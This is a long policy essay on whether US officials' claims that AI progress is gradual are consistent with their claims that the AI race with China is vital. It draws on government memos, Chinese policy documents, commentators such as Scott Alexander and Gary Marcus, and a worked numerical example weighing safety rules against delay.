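Hegseth's version of the race is about adoption as well as military strength. In a memo of 9 January 2026 setting out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told his staff to treat adoption rates and the time taken to improve a system as "decisive variables". His seven flagship projects range from developing drone-swarm tactics to giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading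 AI models. A board meeting monthly would have the power to waive any requirement not written in law.

Unlike Sacks and Krishnan, Hegseth based his case on how fast the models were changing. He described an "unprecedented velocity in the evolution of the frontier AI models", which were getting "smarter and more robust every day", and wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. That deadline would make little sense if each model were only slightly better than the last. Hegseth did not mention AGI, so he did not contradict Krishnan's view that it was not imminent. But anyone arguing that progress was too slow to worry about would have to explain why the Pentagon could not wait a few months for an upgrade.

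Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. His claim is more believable for software that drafts paperwork than for what the memo describes as AI support for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

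### Who told the story of a race

The idea of an AI race with China is older than any of these statements. In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim circulated *When the Chips are Down*, a study of how technology companies have used the idea to get the policies they want. Liu's Transformer article draws largely on the study. The material is mostly public statements by companies, investors and officials, made in testimony to Congress, newspaper advertisements, lobbying campaigns and submissions to the government.

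The account starts in 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. US officials noticed at once, and companies soon found the plan useful for arguing against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

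Defence contractors used the same warning to argue for spending. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. His company, Scale, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

In 2021 a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making tools. Biden imposed export controls the next year. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, the state's bill on frontier models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply to the White House's request for advice on its AI action plan. It invoked China in every proposal, including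 one to loosen copyright limits on the material companies use to train models.

The earliest evidence is about OpenAI. Liu cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Some of these policies conflict. Under Biden, the race was a reason to keep advanced chips out of China. Under Trump, it became a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible, and Nvidia called export controls "misguided". The first policy suits a threshold race, in which a country tries to slow its rival, and the second suits a market-share race. People could use the word "race" to justify both only because they left it undefined.

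Liu allows for exceptions. She writes that some of the people who talk about the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Biden's officials appear to have been among them. The industry was also divided, as Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had paid for work at two of the research centres that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Hashim, one of her co-authors, edits Transformer.

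The study is good evidence that companies benefited from the story and repeated it deliberately. It is weaker evidence that the story caused the policies, because an administration that already disliked regulation or feared China did not need much persuading. A claim can also be true even if the people making it stand to profit, so finding out whether there is a race requires looking at what China is doing.

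### What Beijing says it wants

In August 2025 the State Council published guidelines for its AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), an English translation by a Georgetown University research centre, gives the initiative's purpose as the "broad and deep integration of AI across all industries" and other areas of life. The targets are for adoption. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the State Council wants the penetration rate of AI agents and the latest smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Liu found that the guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence.

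The national plan for 2026 to 2030, the 15th Five-Year Plan, mentions AGI, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), from the consultancy Trivium China, considers it the first important national policy document to do so. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reads the short and careful wording as a sign that Beijing was still focused on nearer applications, and notes that much of the text repeats the AI+ guidelines almost word for word. Liu explains that the Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so it carries less of the American sense of a finish line.

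The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, similarly concluded in *China's Next Technology Push* that Beijing was putting broad deployment first and treating AI as a general-purpose technology. Liu compares this view of AI to the usual view of electricity.

The comparison goes a little too far. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. The five-year plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI.

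Liu answers this last point with two arguments, one about money and one about compute. Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which Liu regards as necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Washington has not pooled its companies' compute either, and those companies are plainly trying to build AGI. The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project counts against the claim that the Chinese state has entered a race, but it does not rule out a race between firms.

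A government's published plans are not proof of what it intends, but an effort on the American scale would be hard to hide, because it would need an enormous number of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. In autumn 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That could change, because American talk of a race could help to start one. When Washington published its action plan in July 2025, many of China's AI specialists were at a conference in Shanghai, as was Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

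### Whether anyone could win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) question whether the race has a prize. They argue that military AI has no finish line, because each side keeps developing dangerous capabilities that the other soon acquires. A country could make its victory last only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If officials mean any of those things by winning, Arbel and Tokson think they should tell the public.

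Their second argument is that knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek soon followed with R1. Chinese companies have also learned more directly from American models through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three of them of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) mentions similar accusations against several Chinese labs. Anthropic favours tight controls on China and is not a neutral source, but if it is right, an American company that speeds up may also speed up its Chinese competitors.

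Arbel and Tokson admit that some knowledge does not leak. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips. These leads depend on factories, huge investment and skills that nobody has fully written down. This is a large concession because chips are part of the American stack. Their argument works well against the idea of a lasting lead in models, but much less well against a lasting lead in the hardware that runs them.

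In their third argument, about business, Arbel and Tokson say that AI models show few network effects. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, and such effects can keep a company on top for a long time. But they say users treat AI models as interchangeable and move to whichever is cheaper or more convenient. That makes it harder to win by market share, though customers can be stuck with a supplier for other reasons, such as the cost of rewriting their software. Arbel and Tokson accept that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages will appear.

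They take the threshold race more seriously when they discuss self-improving AI. They concede that a lead could last if self-improvement brought exponential returns, but they doubt it will, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and hardware and electricity would set limits. The doubled pace that METR reported in November is much less than they would need to see to change their minds, but the whole case against a threshold now depends on the returns levelling off.

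### The best case that the contest is real

The strongest argument for taking the contest seriously is that armies fight with whatever they have when a war begins. This argument doesn't depend on AGI or on the race having a finish line. If America and China went to war over Taiwan, an advantage that was going to disappear in eighteen months could still decide the outcome. No government knows when it will need such an advantage, so each has a reason to try to keep one all the time. Arbel and Tokson grant that military research can bring a temporary edge on the battlefield, but they give little weight to the fact that a war can end before that edge disappears.

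China is also competing for this edge. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritises moving the People's Liberation Army towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. So the case for a military race, unlike the case for a threshold race, does not depend on guesses about whether Beijing secretly wants AGI.

The commercial contest is also real. According to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), in March 2026 Chinese companies had built seven of the 28 most capable language models on one widely used index and were taking market share worldwide with low prices and open models. In July Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end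 coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. Kimi K3 also cost less than those models, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and blamed bans on new data centres and a push to have federal agencies approve models before release. Kimi K3 is good evidence that Chinese companies can compete with American ones for customers, but it does little to support his explanation. Supporters were still campaigning for federal approval, so it could hardly have held back the American models that Kimi K3 had just beaten, and American rules would not have applied to Moonshot anyway.

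In Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI legislation, said "the competition itself is real." He added that people also use it to "unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws, that need to be judged on their own merits.

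## The charge of inconsistency, premise by premise

The complaint that people call AI both ordinary and urgent predates the officials' statements of 2025. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander supposed that AI was no more important than electricity, cars or computers, and asked who had won the race for each. Edison got rich from electricity, but America gained no special advantage, and every developed country now has electric power. Benz and Ford got rich from cars, but later companies such as Toyota became just as important. Alexander argued that the balance of power between countries hardly changed in these cases.

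So anyone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has little reason to fear losing a race for it. Yet he complained that a lot of people "want to have it both ways", dismissing worries about alignment because AI would be just another technology, then refusing to delay AI for the sake of alignment because America had to win.

Alexander was writing about alignment, before Sacks and Krishnan had any official role, but his complaint applies with little change to the dispute over safety rules.

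### The argument in steps

1. AI is improving gradually. No rapid take-off is under way, and AGI is not near.
2. If AI is improving gradually, it is an ordinary technology, as electricity and cars were.
3. Leading in an ordinary technology does not change the balance of power between countries, because the others catch up.
4. So losing an AI race to China would not change the balance of power. (This follows from 1, 2 and 3.)
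5. Losing an AI race to China would change the balance of power.

Statements 4 and 5 contradict each other, so nobody can consistently hold 1, 2, 3 and 5 together. Sacks came close to statement 1 in his August post, where he denied a take-off and called AGI overhyped. He had asserted statement 5 almost word for word in his June speech. But he did not assert 2 or 3, which come from the critics. He can consistently hold both claims if he rejects 2 or 3.

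The argument matters for safety rules because the officials had two reasons for opposing them. They thought the dangers were remote, which depends on statement 1, and they thought delay would help China win, which is alarming only if statement 5 is true. If the critics are right about statements 2 and 3, at least one of these reasons fails. Officials must then either give up statement 5 and accept that a short delay would do little harm, or give up statement 1 and take the dangers of a rapid take-off seriously. Alexander thought that winning a race mattered in the same scenarios in which alignment mattered most.

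Losing one reason does not settle the matter, though. A single good reason can be enough to reject a rule.

### Can a country win an ordinary technology?

Statement 2 confuses speed with importance. Electricity took decades to spread and still transformed industry, so a technology that spreads gradually can still be important, a point Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop in *AI as Normal Technology*. Statement 2 may still be true if "ordinary" means only "like electricity". In that case, the question is whether statement 3 is true of technologies as important as electricity.

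Sacks has offered a counterexample that Alexander's list, which stopped at computers, did not include. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote in July 2026, according to Axios. The internet spread gradually, and American companies did end up running much of it, with profits and influence that most countries have not matched. But China kept out many American services, built its own, and still had the internet, so the example supports the idea of a race for market share much better than one for global dominance.

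Alexander admitted that war is a bigger problem for statement 3. He thought America's brief monopoly on nuclear weapons had been enough to win the Second World War. But he explained that nuclear weapons are a binary technology, which a country either has or lacks, with no slightly worse version that destroys half a city, whereas a country without stealth aircraft still has planes that are only a little less stealthy. He thought that, outside the most extreme scenarios, AI was like the stealth bomber, and a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI.

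He also granted that slightly worse equipment "might tip the balance of a badly timed war", which is what officials who worry about Taiwan fear. Alexander answered that nobody bases car policy on the fear that research on family cars will affect tanks. This is a good reply to someone who uses the military race to argue against rules on chatbots, but the comparison with cars is weak, because armies can use the same models as everyone else. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and predicts that a government could field a new capability of this kind within weeks. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and so has an interest in stressing this, but it is hard to dispute that AI moves easily from civilian to military use.

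Statement 3 is therefore a decent rule of thumb with at least two exceptions, for markets that one country's companies can dominate and for wars that start at the wrong moment. Because of these exceptions, it isn't enough to make the two claims contradictory.

### Contradictions, misfits and double standards

People can reason badly without contradicting themselves. The charge of inconsistency could mean any of these:

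- A contradiction: the statements could not all be true, whatever the world was like.
- Estimates that do not fit: each statement could be true, but only if AI were much more powerful in one than in another.
- A double standard of proof: the speaker demands strong evidence for an unwelcome claim and accepts weak evidence for a welcome one.

The officials of 2025 did not strictly contradict themselves, because AI could progress strongly without a take-off while there was also a race for market share with military consequences.

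The charge that their estimates did not fit together is much stronger. In his August post, which Marginal Revolution reproduces, Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power" because many companies' models had converged on similar capabilities. Sacks thought this convergence had so far kept any one company from winning outright. He did not explain why convergence would not also keep a country from winning outright, even though he said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months.

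The obvious explanation is lock-in, but then America stands to lose mainly sales and influence over buyers. It is hard to see why losing those would be "unthinkable", the word he used at the launch of the action plan. That word suits a threshold race, which matters much less without the rapid take-off he said was not happening.

The action plan and the post differ in a similar way. The plan, which Sacks signed, expects an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Seventeen days later he argued in the post that fears about jobs were overblown because models needed constant prompting and checking. A technology could cause an industrial revolution and still leave most people in work, as earlier ones eventually did. But the plan describes a far more powerful technology than the post does, and Sacks relied on the powerful version when discussing China and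 the limited one when discussing risk. In his defence, officials exaggerate at launches, and it would be a mistake to treat "renaissance" as a forecast.

There is also some evidence of a double standard. In August, Sacks declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" because the take-off they predicted had not happened. In May, he had written that without the mentality behind President Trump's promise to rescind ten regulations for every new one, "we will lose the AI race" (quoted in Zvi's *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, 2025). America had not lost by August either, but he did not take that as refuting his own forecast.

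This is unfair to Sacks on one point. He had real evidence that the contest was close, since anyone could test R1. In 2025 he told an audience that "China is not years behind us in AI," according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. But he lacked good evidence that safety rules would make America lose.

In November 2025, Alexander alleged a different double standard. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares how much the leading safety bills and sales of advanced chips to China would each reduce America's lead. He estimated that the bills would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, or perhaps 2% with the next round of proposals, which would reduce an American model's tenfold advantage in size to about 9.8 times. Large chip sales could cut America's advantage in compute from between ten and thirty times to about two. Alexander complained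 that Sacks nonetheless opposed the safety rules and worked to dismantle the chip controls.

The comparison is damaging if the race is to build the best models, but if the race is for market share, selling chips is a way of winning it, and Sacks can say that he judged both policies by that aim. Alexander also had a test that applies to either kind of race. Some people argue that chip controls backfire because scarcity teaches Chinese engineers to be efficient. He asked them whether America should pass safety rules a hundred times stricter to teach its own engineers the same lesson. He wrote that they "suddenly forget" the argument. The test shows that the argument is bad, but he did not name anyone who made it, so the test doesn't show that any official relied on it.

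### An illustration with numbers

An invented example shows what goes wrong when someone assumes one speed of AI progress to estimate the race and another to estimate the risk. Let g be the pace of AI progress, where 1 is slow and 3 is three times as fast. Suppose a proposed safety rule would delay American companies by half a month, and this delay sets America back by 5g in the race. This loss should grow with g, because companies miss more progress in half a month when progress is faster.

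Suppose also that the rule prevents harm worth 4g², in the same units. One reason to square g is that faster progress brings a larger number of dangerous abilities each year and leaves less time to prepare for each, and the two effects multiply.

| Pace, g | Cost to the race, 5g | Harm prevented, 4g² | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | No rule, by a margin of 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | The rule, by a margin of 6 |
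| 3 | 15 | 36 | The rule, by a margin of 21 |

Someone who believes g is 1 is right to oppose this rule, but should also be fairly relaxed about the race, since the loss from the delay would be only 5. Someone who believes g is 3 is right to worry about the race, and should want the rule anyway.

The mistake is to combine the race stakes under fast progress (15) with the risks under slow progress (4), which makes the rule look terrible, with a margin of 11 against it. No single pace gives a margin close to that, because 5g − 4g² is at most about 1.6, when g is 0.625. Anyone who thinks this rule would be a disaster must be using two different values of g.

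Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. If they combine the race stakes under slow progress (5) with the risks under fast progress (36), they will conclude that the rule is better by 31. Even a firm belief that g is 3 would justify a margin of only 21.

The example proves nothing about real rules, because different numbers give different answers. If the loss from the delay were 3g instead of 5g, the rule would be worth having at both speeds.

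Nobody knows g in advance, either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that g is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 3. The expected loss from the delay is then 6 and the expected harm prevented by the rule is 7.2, so they should want the rule even though they think progress is probably slow. The rule breaks even when the chance of fast progress is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The case for such a rule depends heavily on whether "imminent AGI" is merely unlikely or, as Krishnan put it, "effectively proven wrong".

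Lawmakers could also wait and pass the rule only if progress turned out to be fast, which is sensible if they can act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Congress can take several years to act and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. But he also conceded that any law written in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of missing the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form they would take.

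If the harm grows only in proportion to g, the pace of progress doesn't affect whether the rule is worth having. If the rule prevents harm worth 4g, the comparison is 5 against 4 when progress is slow and 15 against 12 when it is fast, so the rule isn't worth having at any speed. If the harm were worth 6g, the rule would be worth having at every speed. An official who thinks about harm this way cannot go wrong by mixing speeds, but also can't offer slow progress as a reason to reject the rule.

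Fast progress strengthens the case for a rule only if the harm grows faster than the race stakes. Alexander thought it would. He argued that in a rapid take-off people would have no chance to correct an AI at one level before it was far beyond that level, and that everyone he knew who believed in rapid take-offs was a "doomer". Supporters of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, also expect a rapid take-off, but they think that a small lead would become unbeatable and that whoever built superintelligence would be able to control it. They could reasonably conclude that the race stakes grow faster than the harm, and that fast progress is a reason to reject the rule. Their view is consistent, but it depends on fast progress, so an official who says that progress is slow cannot use it.

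Opinion has moved towards Alexander's side of this question even at the frontier companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once a person understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The essayist Rohit Krishnan (not Sriram Krishnan of the White House) is a good example of a consistent opponent of rules who expects slow progress. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he replied to Alexander that compliance slows a company down much more than its cost in salaries suggests. He wanted a separate justification for each rule, and he did not put much weight on AI improving itself without people.

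He applied the same forecast to the race with China. If AI improved itself and the race was close, he thought, every month would matter and a rule that slowed America could be a disaster. If AI remained a useful tool, losing would mean "we're Europe", which was "not that bad". Sacks also doubted that AI would take off, but he was less calm about losing.

### Whose views are they?

Defenders of the administration can reply that different officials said different things. Transformer describes the Trump administration as divided on whether AGI is close. Krishnan said AGI was not close, while Hegseth wrote that frontier models were evolving at an "unprecedented velocity". If each believes what he says, neither is inconsistent.

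A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three officials vote on whether AI progress is slow, whether the race with China is vital, and whether the race can be vital only if progress is fast. The first thinks progress is slow and the race is not vital. The second thinks progress is fast and the race is vital. Both agree that the race can be vital only if progress is fast. The third disagrees, and thinks progress is slow and the race is vital. Each official is consistent, but different two-to-one majorities hold that progress is slow, that the race is vital, and that the race can be vital only if progress is fast, and these three claims contradict one another.

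Members of a coalition often support one policy for different reasons, and there is nothing dishonest about that. But at least one member ought to have a complete case, and Krishnan cannot fill a gap in his case against safety rules by borrowing Hegseth's urgency. The reply also doesn't help Sacks, who both signed the plan and wrote the post.

Critics have made conflicting claims too. In 2023, Alexander wrote that he had trouble worrying about who won a race to a singularity, a burst of progress so fast that life afterwards is hard to imagine. He thought there would be plenty for everyone, and that even Xi Jinping would probably share it. By November 2025 he was writing that people who understood superintelligence were reluctant to let it "fall into the hands of dictators". He may have changed his mind. But if it matters a great deal who gets superintelligence first, the stakes of a race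 under fast progress are higher than he allowed in 2023, and he can't use the earlier essay to play them down.

A campaigner can also make the critics' mistake when quoting others. Citing a sceptic to show that the race is hollow, and an AI company's chief executive to show that the danger is urgent, amounts to setting 5 against 36.

### Other ways to combine the views

How fast AI is progressing, whether the US is in a race with China, and what rules should apply to AI are separate questions, and people outside the administration have combined their answers in very different ways. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticized large language models. Amodei thinks these models may soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, thought in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

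| | Pace of progress | Contest with China | Rules on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 2025 | Strong, but no take-off | America must win | As few as possible |
| Rohit Krishnan, 2025 | Probably gradual | Losing would be bearable | Only specific rules with clear benefits |
| Marcus, 2025–26 | Current methods are near their limits | Nobody will win, so cooperate | Yes, mainly on present harms |
| Amodei, 2026 | Very fast | Democracies must lead, so deny China chips | Yes, with compulsory testing |
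| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Very fast | A few months' lead could be decisive | Safety norms, agreed with rivals once America is clearly winning |

Marcus is the clearest evidence that believing in slow progress does not commit anyone to leaving AI alone. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), he raised a version of Alexander's worry. He wrote that governments were building policy on the premise that AI would change the world, and that if the premise was wrong, America would have given up consumer protections and risked a war over Taiwan for "a mirage".

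Four weeks after GPT-5 came out, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, 2025) argued in The New York Times that making models bigger had "lost steam". Marcus thought the chances of AGI by 2027 were remote, and in the same paragraph called for laws on misinformation, deepfakes, cybercrime, copyright, mental health and energy use. Krishnan had drawn the opposite lesson from the same release.

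Most of the laws on Marcus's list are not safety rules, since they would not require frontier developers to test models or report incidents. But they show that some harms do not depend on how fast AI is improving, which the illustration leaves out. If a rule also prevented 2 units of harm that AI was already doing, it would be worth 6 at the slow pace, more than its cost of 5.

Marcus's forecast has held up less well than his reasoning, since METR's measurements show progress speeding up after GPT-5. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he was still arguing from the limits of the technology. In *China has all but caught up*, he wrote that America should stop trying to win and instead help build a "CERN for AI", an idea he first proposed in 2016. It would be modelled on the European physics laboratory, and its results would belong to everyone. When Sacks used Kimi K3 as an argument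 against regulation, Marcus replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap for reasons other than regulation.

Amodei disagrees with Sacks about the pace of AI progress, how AI should be regulated and the purpose of the race. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He rejects the idea that the aim of the race is to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

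Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, in February 2025 that racing and slowing down "aren't really opposed". If America and China were neck and neck, he said, both would find it rational to press on, and safety laws would suffer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table shows the same problem. Amodei's solution is for America to be far enough ahead that it can slow down safely. Anthropic proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months. Spending half a month on testing matters much less with a lead that long than with a lead of three months.

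The weak point is how China would respond. If it fell two years behind, it could well try harder to catch up, especially if it believed the comparison with swordsmen. In September 2026, Amodei argued in an essay that the industry must slow itself down and asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes China's response.

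Many people who fear AI also criticize Amodei. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a Mowshowitz post from before this change of emphasis, reports that many of them thought Anthropic had sold out by stressing the "need to beat China", which suited its business. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in this position, since chip controls hurt its competitors, but that does not make the position incoherent.

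Aschenbrenner's position is also coherent, and it depends heavily on his dates. According to Transformer, he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China, then started a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests in energy, chips and data centres. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that the desperate measures he recommended would be unnecessary if AGI came a decade later than 2027. The article cites a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that work such as AI research would be automated by 2060, which now looks very late. But its point doesn't depend on the survey, and someone who shares Aschenbrenner's urgency but not his forecast needs another reason for it.

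### Arguing from a race one does not believe in

In a May 2025 post, Zvi Mowshowitz opposed the administration's chip sales and accused the government of being determined to lose the race in the name of winning it. If officials insisted on putting the race first, he wrote, the least they could do was "to try and actually win it". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, responded that critics can do damage by making this kind of argument.

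Ngo called this "a bizarre pair of claims" from someone who feared the race. He asked why anyone would correct opponents whose mistake is slowing down something dangerous. He compared it to his own urge to lecture shopkeepers on economics when they charge less than the market price out of kindness. He also told the joke about an engineer who goes to the guillotine after the blade has jammed twice, looks up, and explains how to fix it. Ngo also thought that urging America to win would discourage international cooperation.

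A LessWrong user called orthonormal replied that Mowshowitz was arguing that "X implies Y". X was the claim that America should build superintelligence before China does, which Mowshowitz rejects, and Y was the claim that America should limit where its chips go, which he accepts. He was writing for people who believed X and denied Y. Orthonormal is right about the logic, since people can reason from a premise they reject, and anyone who charges an opponent with inconsistency has to reason from the opponent's premises.

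Ngo objects that someone who finds two of their beliefs in conflict can drop either one. An official who accepts that slow AI progress conflicts with a vital race against China might worry less about China, but might just as easily decide that progress must be fast after all, and end up closer to Aschenbrenner than to Alexander. The numbered statements don't settle which belief to give up, so critics who want less racing have to argue separately that the race is not worth running.

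In the post, Mowshowitz calls putting the race ahead of humanity's survival a mistake, though an understandable one, and argues that more work on safety would help America win anyway. Nobody who read the whole post would think he wanted a faster race, but a busy official who saw only the line about trying to win might think so.

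## First defence: AI as an important but ordinary technology

An official who wants to keep both beliefs has to explain why a slow technology is worth hurrying for. One defence accepts the critics' view that AI is an ordinary technology, like electricity, but denies statement 3 of their argument, that leading in an ordinary technology does not change the balance of power. AI might take decades to transform the economy, with no take-off along the way, and the countries that used it most and sold it to everyone else might still end up richer and stronger than their rivals.

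The defence puts AI in the same class as the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, because they have uses in almost every industry, keep improving for a long time and make other inventions possible. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI meets all three conditions, and its largest effects may come from the inventions it makes possible.

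### Why use lags behind capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to become far more advanced and to transform the economy, but over decades. They reject rapid take-off scenarios and regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies.

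The argument depends on separating four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through a society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Even when an invention is sudden, the other steps may still be slow.

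Where mistakes have serious consequences, a technology can take decades to come into use after it is invented. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for purposes such as estimating criminal or insurance risk. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

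Habits and workplaces also change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

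Other writers see much faster change. According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), people have taken up AI faster and more widely than personal computers, the internet or smartphones. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the Substack writer oliviahelens objects that smartphones and search engines are better comparisons than the personal computer, and that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted".

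These objections do little to weaken the defence, which requires only that AI change people's work slowly. A technology can reach a billion people quickly and still take a long time to change their work. Even oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

This defence is also stronger than Sriram Krishnan's appeal to GPT-5, because it doesn't depend on frontier models improving slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods can be "arbitrarily sped up". They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 came out, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) suggested that anyone won over by the disappointing release might not have understood the thesis. They do not regard AGI as a turning point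 either. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre to which both belong, summarises their view that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion rather than sudden breakthroughs. An official could therefore accept every time horizon that METR has published and still expect the economy to change gradually.

### Races between countries, and what to do about risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think races to cut corners on safety are an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat operators, mining companies and meatpackers all cut corners until regulation made them bear the costs of their carelessness. Self-driving cars are the example closest to AI. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, whereas Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Four or five companies are a small sample,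 and Waymo also had funding from Google's parent company, but the example at least shows that safety and commercial success can go together.

Narayanan and Kapoor see even less reason for countries to race in this way, because the harm from careless adoption falls mostly on the careless country. If an American hospital buys a bad diagnostic tool, the tool harms American patients. The two authors compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. Countries did not race to build unsafe power stations as they raced to build bombs. In many places, fear of accidents turned the public against nuclear power and badly limited its growth.

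"AI as Normal Technology" allows for one exception. A government in a great-power conflict might accept harm at home to make its AI industry the global winner. In April 2025 the paper found no sign of this, since the talk of a race with China was about developing models and nobody was rushing to put them to use. But the exception resembles what critics say the administration was doing when it opposed safety rules to win a race for market share.

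Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use their essay to defend the administration, since Sacks and Hegseth both gave military reasons for hurrying. An official who justifies hurrying on military grounds can't rely on the essay for reassurance about the risks, because it doesn't cover military AI.

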